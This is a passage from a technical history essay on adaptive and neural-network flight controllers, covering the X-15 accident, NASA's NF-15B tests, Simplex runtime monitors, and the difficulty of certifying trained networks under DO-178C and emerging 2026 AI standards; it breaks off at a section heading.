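Other evidence suggests that the accident changed less than one might expect. NASA engineers were already debating adaptive control in 1964, when Adkins and Taylor set out the "pro and con" in *Adaptive flight control systems*. Parks published his Lyapunov redesign in 1966, so the move towards stability proofs had also begun before the accident. Thompson and Welsh reported in 1970 that operational aircraft were flying with adaptive controllers. They doubted that those aircraft needed adaptive controllers,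 but their main reason did not depend on the accident. The other two X-15s had flown well with fixed gains at speeds above Mach 6.

The crash may still have made individual engineers more wary in ways that nobody wrote down.

### One loss in 65 flights

The 1967 accident was enough to show that a controller that lowers its gain when it detects an oscillation can fail to detect one in time. Adams's flight also showed that an experiment nobody considered critical could disable part of the steering through its effect on the controller's gain.

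It is much harder to identify the cause of an accident when so many things had to go wrong together. A tested experiment, a clearer instrument, a heading display on the ground or faster actuators might each have saved Adams. Investigators can call the lack of any one of these the cause, and their choice depends partly on what they know how to fix.

A single accident is even weaker evidence of how dangerous a type of controller is. One loss in 65 flights is a rate of 1.5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 12. The other two X-15s made 134 flights without a fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that fixed gains were safer. Even if all 199 flights had been equally dangerous, there was a one-in-three chance that the single fatal accident would happen to the X-15-3. That aircraft also made all four of the programme's flights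 above 300,000 feet, so it may well have faced more danger than the others whatever controller it carried.

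## Flight tests of learned controllers and the monitors around them

Barshi and colleagues thought Adams would probably have prevented the X-15's final oscillation if he had switched off its adaptive controller. Three decades later, NASA began flying neural networks in the controls of a modified F-15 fighter under the Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which ran from 1999 to 2009 in partnership with Boeing. By 2006, software could switch the network off without waiting for the pilot.

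### A network trained on the ground

The first network only reproduced the F-15's wind-tunnel data, such as how strongly the nose pitches when a tail surface moves. Engineers trained it before flight, and a conventional optimal controller used these numbers to recalculate its gains during the flight. Tech Briefs reports that the network first flew passively, running on live data but sending its outputs only to recording instruments. Later it sent them to the controller, and the pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional mode.

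Flight International reported 15 flights in four weeks, the last on 23 April 1999, at 16,000 to 34,000 feet and Mach 0.6 to 1.2. NASA said that the system worked extremely well but "overshot a bit" in pitch, and that some pilots considered it "a bit sloppy".

In 2003 the F-15 carried a network that learned in flight, but the controls never used what it learned. Emami and colleagues point out that the controller was therefore not yet really adaptive. NASA's press release, which SpaceNews published, described the network as a step toward "learning, thinking, aircraft".

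By then a learning network had already steered a smaller aircraft, the X-36, a tailless research aircraft built at 28 per cent of the size of a fighter. A pilot flew it from a ground station, so a crash would have destroyed the aircraft without killing the pilot. It made 31 flights in 1997, and in December 1998 Boeing and the Air Force Research Laboratory flew it twice more with a neural network that compensated for simulated failures of its control surfaces. Two flights were only enough to show that the method could work, but the next F-15 controller also drew on a design by Anthony Calise and colleagues for a tailless fighter.

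### Learning in flight

That controller flew in early 2006. It compared the aircraft's response with a reference model, as the adaptive controllers of the 1960s had done, and used simplified equations of flight to calculate how far to move each control surface. Ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error, and the network added a further correction when the error was large.

The network was tiny by today's standards. For each axis, it added up inputs multiplied by adjustable weights, with seven inputs for pitch, six for roll and ten for yaw. A control engineer from 1980 would have recognised the design, including its Lyapunov proof that the error and the weights stay bounded. The design also had two of the repairs that followed Rohrs's simulations, a dead zone and limits on the weights.

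*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes the tests from the point of view of the pilots and engineers. The team had also planned supersonic flights, but dropped them because of design difficulties and limited resources. It settled on altitudes of 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds from 275 knots to Mach 0.95. All the pilot ratings came from a single condition, Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet.

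The software could simulate two kinds of damage. One made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, responded to the airflow. The other froze the left half of the horizontal tail. The two halves normally move together to pitch the aircraft and in opposite directions to help roll it. With one half frozen, pulling the stick back produces half the usual pitching and an unwanted roll.

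Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), while holding formation with another aircraft. Both gave the undamaged F-15 a 2 for fine tracking. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for the frozen tail:

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, learning off | Pilot A, learning on | Pilot B, learning off | Pilot B, learning on |
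|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was in level flight | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A gave the 5 on an early flight that ended before the pilot could try the network. On a later flight, still without the network's learning, the same pilot gave the same failure a 3. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes concluded that the pilots were learning to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. Comparing the early 5 with the 3 for the network would therefore have meant attributing the pilot's own improvement to the software.

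Pilot B's two 7s were an unpleasant surprise. With learning on, the aircraft began to roll from side to side as the pilot tried to correct it, a fault engineers call a pilot-induced oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the weights recorded in flight into a simple model of the aircraft and found that one weight, which carried roll signals into the pitch axis, had grown large and distorted the roll response. A larger weight in the roll network would have corrected this, but the dead zone had stopped that weight from changing. The team had set the dead zone's threshold at 120 per cent of the errors it saw in a healthy aircraft, and the roll errors stayed below it even during the oscillation. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but might have made it too sensitive.

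In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a deeper problem, closely resembling the one Rohrs had described in 1982. The controller calculated one of the network's inputs from the same error that drove the learning. The input and the error usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction and raise the gain. Because there was a delay of about a twentieth of a second between the network and the flight computer, a high gain caused oscillations, which made the weight grow even faster. The dead zones and weight limits limited this feedback. The Lyapunov proof was little help to the pilots, because a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft hard to fly.

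Burken and colleagues removed that input, gave each axis a single, smaller dead zone, slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres and made unused weights decay. In banking manoeuvres with the frozen tail, the largest error in roll rate fell from about 14 degrees per second to 7. The average rating for fine tracking was 4 without learning, worsened to 5 with the first network and improved to 3 with the new one. The redesign seems to have helped, though Burken and colleagues caution that a definitive rating would need more data.

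The network did better from the start when the damage made the aircraft less stable. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the stability margins measured for the most severe canard failure the team had flown with learning on. With learning, the phase margin was 46 degrees, compared with 17 without it, and the loop's gain could fall by 44 per cent instead of 18 before the aircraft became unstable.

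But the weights did not settle. When the pilot repeated a test of moving the stick back and forth faster and faster, the network kept raising the gain, which reduced the margin at high frequencies. The network learned only from the tracking error and did not measure the margin, so it would react to a lost margin only when the aircraft began to oscillate. Bosworth thought a gust or a sudden turn to avoid a collision might affect the learning similarly.

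Bomben and colleagues added that the controller had needed a lot of tuning, which "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". This criticism from the project's own pilots and engineers is serious because the system was built to handle unforeseen failures.

### The Simplex architecture

NASA could fly an imperfect controller because it did not have to trust the controller. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the *Simplex architecture*, a general scheme for using untrusted controllers safely. The untrusted controller runs the plant most of the time. A *runtime monitor*, a simple program that engineers can check thoroughly, switches control to a trusted backup controller while the backup can still keep the plant safe. Rohrs and colleagues had suggested something similar in 1985, when they wrote about backups and safety nets.

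Suppose a learned controller is driving a car towards a wall. Nobody can predict what it will do, but the engine cannot accelerate the car by more than 3 metres per second squared. The backup does nothing except brake at 5 metres per second squared until the car stops. From a speed v, it needs v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres. The *recoverable set* consists of every combination of speed v and distance d for which the backup can still prevent a crash:

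d ≥ v²/10.

At 20 metres per second, the car is recoverable if it is at least 40 metres from the wall. The backup must take over from the learned controller before the car reaches that line. Suppose the monitor checks the car ten times a second and finds it 40.5 metres from the wall. The learned controller then accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check, the car is 38.5 metres away and moving at 20.3 metres per second, so it needs 41.2 metres to stop. Even if the backup brakes immediately, the car hits the wall at about 5 metres per second.

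The monitor therefore has to look one step ahead. It lets the learned controller continue only if the car will still be recoverable at the next check, whatever that controller does in the meantime. In a tenth of a second at full acceleration, the car gains 0.3 metres per second and travels 0.1v + 0.015 metres, so the switching rule is to brake unless

d − (0.1v + 0.015) ≥ (v + 0.3)²/10.

At 20 metres per second, the test requires about 43.2 metres. A car 43 metres from the wall fails, and the backup stops it 3 metres before the wall. A car that passes will still be recoverable a tenth of a second later, when the monitor checks again. If the car starts in the recoverable set, this argument holds for the whole drive and for any learned controller, including one that keeps learning.

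For a more complicated plant, engineers can use a Lyapunov function V for the backup controller. If V falls under the backup everywhere in the region where V is below some value c, the plant will never leave that region, which can then serve as the recoverable set. Actuator limits restrict the size of this set. For the earlier plant x' = x + u, if u cannot exceed 1 in either direction, no controller can bring x back once it has passed 1.

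Even when the scheme works, a cautious monitor reduces performance because it often interrupts a good controller, and the plant then performs only as well as its backup controller.

### The monitors on the F-15

The F-15's protection resembled Simplex, but it relied mainly on fixed limits rather than a calculated recoverable set. Larson, Burken and colleagues explain in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* why the aircraft needed this protection. Its ordinary flight control system had four copies, but the network ran on a single research computer. The engineers worried most about a *hardover*, in which a fault drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there.

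Their first monitor tracked the aircraft's speed, altitude, attitude, rotation and acceleration. If any of them left its permitted range, the conventional control laws took over. The engineers tested the monitor with a simulated hardover that pitched the nose up. It switched at 6 g, but by then the aircraft was rotating so fast that the acceleration peaked at about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never switched because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit. The pilots had asked that no disengagement add more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways.

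The solution was a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands without waiting for the aircraft to respond. It allowed rapid changes within a narrow window that could itself move only slowly, so the network could make small corrections at once and large ones gradually. If a command stayed at the edge of the window, the limiter held it there and signalled the network to stop learning. After a tenth to a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, it switched control to the conventional system. With this limiter, the same pitch hardover produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

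Bomben and colleagues report that the limiter disengaged the network a few times when the pilots flew aggressively, but not during normal flying. The pilots had three ways to switch the system off, and they flew the formation tests farther from the other aircraft than usual in case a disengagement made the F-15 jump. Turning on the network and a simulated failure could take 14 switch and button presses, and the control room had to approve each selection.

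### When a backup does not help

A monitor is useful only if there is something safe to switch to. The damage in the F-15 tests was simulated in software, so disengaging gave the pilot a healthy aircraft again. Even so, the team ruled out larger simulated failures because the sudden return to normal would have been too violent. If a tail surface had really jammed, disengaging would not have freed it, and the conventional control laws might not have been able to control the aircraft. The backup may therefore fail under the same damage for which engineers most wanted a learning controller.

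In other cases a backup exists but nobody can calculate the safe set. The F-15 engineers wanted a monitor that would predict the loads on the airframe, because a damaged aircraft can use its control surfaces in combinations that strain the structure. Their model predicted 45 loads at 20 places but needed more memory than the flight processor had, and they later decided it would not have been accurate enough anyway. Instead, they restricted the tests to manoeuvres with predicted loads of at most 70 per cent of the design limit and watched the loads from the ground. Most measured loads stayed below that figure, but a few on the ailerons reached 84 per cent.

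The monitor also depends on its sensors and on its model of the backup. In the car example, a sensor that reads 5 metres too far will let the learned controller carry on at a true distance of 38.5 metres, when the car needs 40 metres to stop. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres, and the rule switches far too late. The rule also switches too late if the brakes take half a second to respond, because the car travels another 10 metres in that time. Larger allowances would solve each of these problems, as long as the engineer knows how large the errors can be.

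### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to imitate other aircraft. In December 2022, agents trained by machine learning flew it for more than 17 hours. The agents chose the manoeuvres in simulated air combat, which is a broader role than compensating for damage.

The US defence research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A had made 21 test flights for the agency's air-combat programme between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it practised dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the AI, but DARPA said they had not needed to during the dogfights. The agency did not say who had won. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, flew in the X-62A while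 AI controlled it.

DARPA also said that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. This weakens the flights as evidence of safety, because they did not test one fixed controller 21 times.

### What NASA's verification teams still lacked

People at NASA also worked on how to verify learning controllers. In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues argued that such software is predictable in principle, contrary to a common complaint, because it does the same thing every time when given the same inputs and starting values. Engineers had to show that the learning settles on a good answer repeatably and quickly enough, and stays stable on the way.

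No general method could guarantee that a controller would learn the best solution. A learning rule that reduces error at every step can stop at a solution that is better than any nearby but not the best overall, and where it stops depends on where it starts. Engineers cannot fix the starting point in advance, because a pilot may have to restart the controller in flight. There was also no general way to guarantee that learning would finish within a given time, and a damaged aircraft may allow only a few seconds.

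Jacklin and colleagues also repeated Åström's warning about bad data. A controller that works well hardly changes its commands, so it may start learning from sensor noise. They said the usual remedies were very difficult to verify, and they advised against using a learning system where a table of preset gains would do.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues worked on a tool that would show in flight how far to trust the network, by calculating a band of uncertainty around its output. In a simulated canard failure, the band was narrow at first, widened after the failure and narrowed again as the network learned. The band could help a monitor decide when to intervene, although the aircraft may still be unsafe when the band is narrow. The researchers also pointed out that engineers had yet to define adequate handling during and after a failure.

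The flights did not settle these questions. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes still had no good measure of how much unwanted roll a pitch command may cause. Slides for the 2009 paper by Burken and colleagues include the question "How can we certify a Neural Network?" and say that the presentation does not answer some of its questions. They also say that research on adaptive control diminished because of the X-15 crash, so people at NASA still believed this. The F-15 retired in January 2009. According to Emami and colleagues, the programme left NASA concerned about the complexity of adaptive controllers and their unpredictable behaviour, and in its next project NASA looked for simpler designs that engineers could verify.

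The F-15 engineers had built the learned controller themselves, wanted it to succeed and had permission to fly it as an experiment, but they found faults that would worry anyone who had to put it into an airliner. This is good evidence that the resistance to learned controllers was not only about professional standing or rules.

### The evidence from a few dozen flights

The F-15 flights were most valuable for showing where the engineers' expectations were wrong. The canard failures were milder than the simulation had predicted, and the pilots adapted to the frozen tail better than anyone had expected. A single flight can expose such mistakes. It can also prove that a learning controller can fly a real aircraft with real sensor noise, which sceptics could reasonably have doubted in 1990.

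A few dozen flights provide very little evidence about rare failures. If 21 similar flights end without an accident, the true risk could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence. Certifying an airliner would take far more hours than any of these programmes flew. The F-15 ratings also came from two pilots at one speed and altitude, with failures the engineers had chosen in advance.

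Supervision makes the record harder to interpret because a safe landing depends on the network, the monitor and the pilot together. If the monitor intervenes, the network may have failed, or the monitor may have intervened unnecessarily. To estimate the risk of the network alone, engineers would need to know how often the monitor intervened and what would have happened if it had not. Bomben and colleagues report "a few instances" in which the floating limiter disengaged the system, but they do not give the number or say how many were necessary.

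## Certification rules and the limits of testing

NASA's F-15 engineers did not settle how to certify a neural network. The question is hardest for airliners, which may not carry passengers until an authority such as the FAA or EASA has approved their design. Engineers wrote the approval rules for software that people design line by line, and those rules do not fit a trained network. Developers can't rely on longer testing instead, because the worst failures must be so rare that they would never see one in any practical test programme.

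### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion target

Approval begins with a hazard assessment. Engineers list the aircraft's functions, such as braking or keeping the cabin pressurised, and work out what would happen if each one stopped or acted at the wrong moment. They put each failure in a severity class. The class sets the highest acceptable failure rate and an *assurance level*, which determines how strictly developers have to work.

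| Severity class | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight inconvenience | No strict figure | D |

Failures with no effect on safety come under level E, which adds no requirements for software.

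Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. If an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, the allowable rate for each is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that, at this rate, a particular critical system has about a one in ten chance of failing even once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many such systems, they did not consider the requirement unreasonable.

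Engineers can reach this figure for hardware by duplicating parts. If two pumps fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This doesn't work for two computers that run the same program, because they contain the same design faults.

Littlewood and Strigini note that the 10⁻⁹ requirement excludes software faults. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements of the development work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Software therefore gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

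A companion standard, ARP4754, covers the aircraft and system development that comes before the software. Both standards are recommendations. According to *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA by NASA and Honeywell, following them is one acceptable way to satisfy the regulations, but not the only one.

### One requirement, from the aircraft to a line of code

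Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing. They destroy the wings' lift and press the wheels onto the runway. If they rose just before touchdown, the aircraft could drop out of the air, so engineers would class that failure as catastrophic and develop the software to level A. A simplified chain of requirements might look like this:

1. The aircraft must not extend its ground spoilers in flight.
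2. The spoiler system may extend them only when both main legs of the landing gear carry weight and the thrust levers are at idle.
3. The software must compute its command from three true-or-false signals: left, right and idle.
4. The code contains the line "extend = left AND right AND idle".

ARP4754 covers the first two steps and DO-178C covers the rest. A reviewer can trace any line of code back to the hazard. If a line can't be traced to a requirement, the developers have to remove or justify it.

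The tests come from the requirements, and coverage measures how much of the code they exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement, which one test can do here. At level A, they must also show that each signal can change the result by itself. That takes four tests, one with all three signals true and three that each set a different signal to false.

Suppose a programmer typed OR instead of the second AND. With all three signals true, the spoilers would still extend as they should, so testing only that case would miss the mistake. The test with only "idle" false would catch it, because the spoilers would extend when they should stay down.

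### Where a trained network breaks the chain

If a small neural network trained on recordings of thousands of landings replaces that line, the new code contains only the network's arithmetic. A few test inputs are enough to run every line and take every branch, which gives full coverage. The tests would reach full coverage just as easily if the network's weights were random, even though the aircraft might then extend its spoilers at any time.

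Code coverage reveals little about a neural network's behaviour because that behaviour depends on the weights, and the code that uses them is the same for every task. The weights can't be traced to any requirement. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on their draft standard for machine learning, explains that the machine produces the low-level design, which nobody can trace directly to what the aircraft needs. EASA (2026) also accepts that requirements passed down from the aircraft may not fully describe how a learned model behaves.

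The network as a whole can still have a requirement, such as "extend the spoilers only on the ground". A solver can check such a requirement exhaustively for some small networks, such as those for ACAS Xu. Otherwise, developers must rely largely on tests of the finished network.

### Three billion hours without a failure

Two papers from 1993, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, explain why testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* sets out the arithmetic in detail.

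If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

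Limits on less severe failures take less testing to verify. The limit for hazardous failures takes 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. The limit for major failures takes 300,000 hours, which a hundred copies of the system could complete in about four months.

This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests are a fair sample of real operation. Butler and Finelli point out that a changing failure rate would require even more testing. The failure rate of a controller that learns in flight is likely to change. Testers also have to recognise every wrong answer, which can take longer than running the test.

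The software also must not change during the tests. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a repair may introduce a worse fault than the one it fixes, and that only another long run without failures can give much confidence that it has not. Retraining a network raises the same problem because it can change the network's behaviour on any input.

Many engineers hoped to save testing time by extrapolating from how reliability improved as programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which the share of inputs that made a program fail fell from 98 to 0.08 per cent as programmers worked through six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target for a ten-hour flight, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini report a similar pattern in a command and control system, where almost 12 times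 as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testing finds the common faults early, and the ones that remain are rare and slow to find.

Another idea was to have separate teams write different programs for the same task, so that one could still work if the other failed. If each program fails independently once in 100,000 hours, the two will almost never fail together. But if even one failure in a thousand affects both, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Butler and Finelli found no way to verify independence at these levels, because measuring how often the programs fail together would again take billions of hours. Two networks trained on the same data seem even less likely to fail independently, since neither will have been trained on the rare cases missing from that data.

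Developers can now simulate the flights instead. If 10,000 processors each simulate flight 1,000 times faster than real time, they cover three billion hours in under two weeks, so the number of hours is no longer the main obstacle. But simulated hours are good evidence only if gusts, sensor faults and pilots' mistakes occur in them as often as in real flight, including combinations that arise once in a billion hours. Nobody has enough records to set those frequencies. The F-15 did not always behave as the simulation had predicted, even for failures that NASA's engineers had chosen themselves.

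### How much prior evidence can help

The 3/n rule also leaves out everything engineers know about a system before they test it. If they have good reasons to think the design is sound, they should need fewer hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that combining different kinds of evidence would help, but concluded that it would not be enough for the most critical systems.

For example, suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and think that a faulty version would fail once in 10,000 hours. They run it for 100,000 hours, which a hundred copies can do in six weeks. If a fault existed, the chance of seeing no failure would be about 1 in 22,000. After a run without failures, the expected failure rate is therefore about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, half the permitted rate.

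If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, however, a clean run of 100,000 hours is likely whether or not the fault exists. The expected failure rate is still about 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 90 times the target. To meet the target, the engineers would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure before testing that the program had no such fault. Such faults do exist. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

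That degree of confidence is realistic for the spoiler rule. Its three true-or-false signals have only eight combinations, so a tester can try them all, and a reviewer can see what each signal is for. Trained networks lack this kind of evidence, so prior evidence helps them much less than it helps conventional software, except where someone can prove the property that matters.

### What NASA and Honeywell found about adaptive controllers

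Wilkinson and colleagues examined how far a controller that learns in flight could meet the objectives of DO-178C. They left out networks that stop changing after training. At the time, no commercial aircraft used an adaptive controller of this kind, although Boeing was using adaptive control in a guided bomb, the Joint Direct Attack Munition.

Researchers found that testing fails for two reasons. Even within fixed limits, a learned parameter can take infinitely many values, so nobody can check the requirements at every one. Testers also find it hard to define the correct output, because it depends on what the controller has learned so far. With the spoiler rule, by contrast, they know the correct output before they run the test.

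Testers of ordinary software divide the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, test each group and measure coverage. Wilkinson and colleagues wanted equivalent methods for everything a controller might learn, but reported that "these techniques are not known".

They recommended relying less on tests and more on mathematical analysis, which the supplements to DO-178C already allow. They also proposed limits on what the controller may learn, with a monitor and a fallback in case it exceeds them. Some of their safety objectives repeat lessons from earlier adaptive controllers. The controller must not learn from noise, a danger Åström had warned about in 1985, and switching it on or off must not jolt the aircraft, a problem that had worried the F-15 team.

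Limits alone would not have kept the loop stable in the first Rohrs simulation. Wilkinson and colleagues also wanted proofs that the adaptation was stable and would converge.

They concluded that the regulations needed no major change. This seems optimistic, because some of the methods they considered necessary did not exist and they had not finished comparing their example with the objectives of DO-178C. They also acknowledged that a controller that reorganises itself after a large change in the aircraft may have no backup.

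Rushby prefers a more limited use of adaptive controllers, within the Simplex architecture. An adaptive controller would fine-tune the flight, with certified backup controllers that are safe but not especially efficient. He is much less hopeful about using adaptive controllers on damaged aircraft, because certification needs a statement of the damage the controller can handle, and he considers it almost impossible to write a useful one.

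### The rules for machine learning at the end of 2026

Rules for trained networks have taken much longer than the people writing them expected. In 2020 Mark Roboff, chairman of the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, wrote in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety* that the committee was working towards a standard by autumn 2022. He added that EASA planned to have the first AI component certified by 2025.

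The standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. Reviewers sent in about 1,800 comments on a version balloted in early 2025. That August, the committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a later target of 31 December 2026, more than four years after the original date.

The first edition will cover only models that developers train offline on labelled examples, and only for functions at level C or below. This excludes every function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee describes the level C limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Level C is also the highest level at which a developer could realistically collect enough failure-free hours of testing.

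Below that limit, the committee deals with the broken chain by treating the trained models and the data processing around them as a single unit. Developers trace requirements down to the unit as usual. Inside it, they have to justify their data, training and tests instead of tracing each weight.

The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". But it also describes a finished model as either correct or incorrect, like other software. These two views are hard to combine, because a network that finds the runway on 99.5 per cent of approaches meets a 99 per cent threshold but is still wrong on one approach in 200.

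A runtime monitor, a simple and fully certified program that can override the network, might allow more ambitious uses. If it acts in time, the network's failure may not be catastrophic. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), by engineers from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and others, concluded that such monitors could keep a system safe enough if they detected and stopped bad behaviour quickly. A monitor for the spoilers could use the original three-signal rule, but then there would be little reason to have the network.

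On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, which set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the rules apply to systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and cover supervised and unsupervised learning but not yet reinforcement learning. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

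EASA's guidance has moved ahead of its rules. In June 2026 the agency released a draft concept paper that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation". EASA expects advanced automation to bring new kinds of operation in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent. The earlier concept papers were also only guidance, but EASA has already applied them to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

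The forecast that a component would be certified by 2025 also seems to have failed. EASA's account of its AI work, prepared for a September 2026 meeting of aviation directors, lists guidance, research and proposals, but no certified component.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours small steps, starting with low-risk uses. It also plans to rely on industry standards, so the delay to ARP6983 affects its plans too. In June 2026, the FAA and EASA said their leaders would regularly review certification methods and flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

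Industry engineers, as well as regulators, seem to have contributed to these delays. Engineers from Airbus and Thales chair the European side of the committee, even though manufacturers would profit if they could certify more powerful systems. The AVSI engineers likewise expected that the first networks in commercial aircraft would not learn in service. Of the three explanations for the resistance, sound reasoning fits this evidence better than rules imposed from outside, though companies may also fear liability if they approve too much too soon.

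### Whether a network could take a pilot's test

Roboff suggested a different approach, based on how authorities license pilots. A pilot completes a set course of training and then takes a test flight with an examiner, called a check ride. The examiner doesn't inspect the neurons in the pilot's brain. Similarly, a network could train on approved data and then take a demanding test in a simulator.

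The analogy is a useful reminder that aviation already trusts pilots, whose judgment nobody can trace to requirements. But a check ride works because examiners know a great deal about people. A pilot who lands well in several crosswinds will probably manage a slightly different one, whereas a network may fail because of a change in the light that no human would notice. Pilots also make their mistakes separately, and an airliner carries two of them, but all aircraft with the same network have the same weakness. The FAA's roadmap warns against treating AI as if it were a person, which seems wise for certification.

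### Standards for cars

Carmakers face the same technical problem but fewer formal requirements. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and most of the relevant standards are voluntary. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers list the situations in which the car might behave dangerously and then search for ones they have missed. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI components and covers their data, training and monitoring on the road. UL 4600, which is for self-driving vehicles, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. AI labs have since borrowed the idea. UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design or a particular test, so developers can use whatever evidence suits their system, but the value of the safety case depends heavily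 on how hard the assessors look for gaps.

### Whether the rules measure safety

Critics of aviation's approach object that it measures how carefully developers worked more than how safe their product is. Nobody has shown that software meeting all 71 objectives for level A fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers apply them to everything else. In a later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, they called for more rigorous use of evidence about the development process.

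Some regulators have admitted the problem. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner that depended on digital flight controls. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, as conceding that it could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that following a standard can mean missing a chance to reduce risk. It shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case. Standards are unlikely to require this measurement because it isn't practical in every case, so a developer who does only what the standard requires may never try it.

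The process still has value, though these are good objections to treating compliance as proof of a failure rate. The four tests of the spoiler rule examine the product itself and can catch a real mistake. Airliners have also flown for decades with software developed under DO-178 and its revisions, and coding errors have rarely contributed to fatal accidents. That record is encouraging, although backup systems and well-trained pilots deserve some of the credit.

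Wrong requirements have done more harm. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind, touching down on one main landing gear first. The software held back the spoilers for about nine seconds because its conditions for detecting a landing had not been met. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On each, software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing's hazard assessment had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In both cases the software did what its requirements specified, so testing more of the code would not have helped.

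The criticism is stronger for machine learning because the new standards have no track record yet. Developers who choose and document their data carefully will plausibly produce networks that fail less often, but nobody has the years of service experience to confirm it.

### What a certificate would establish

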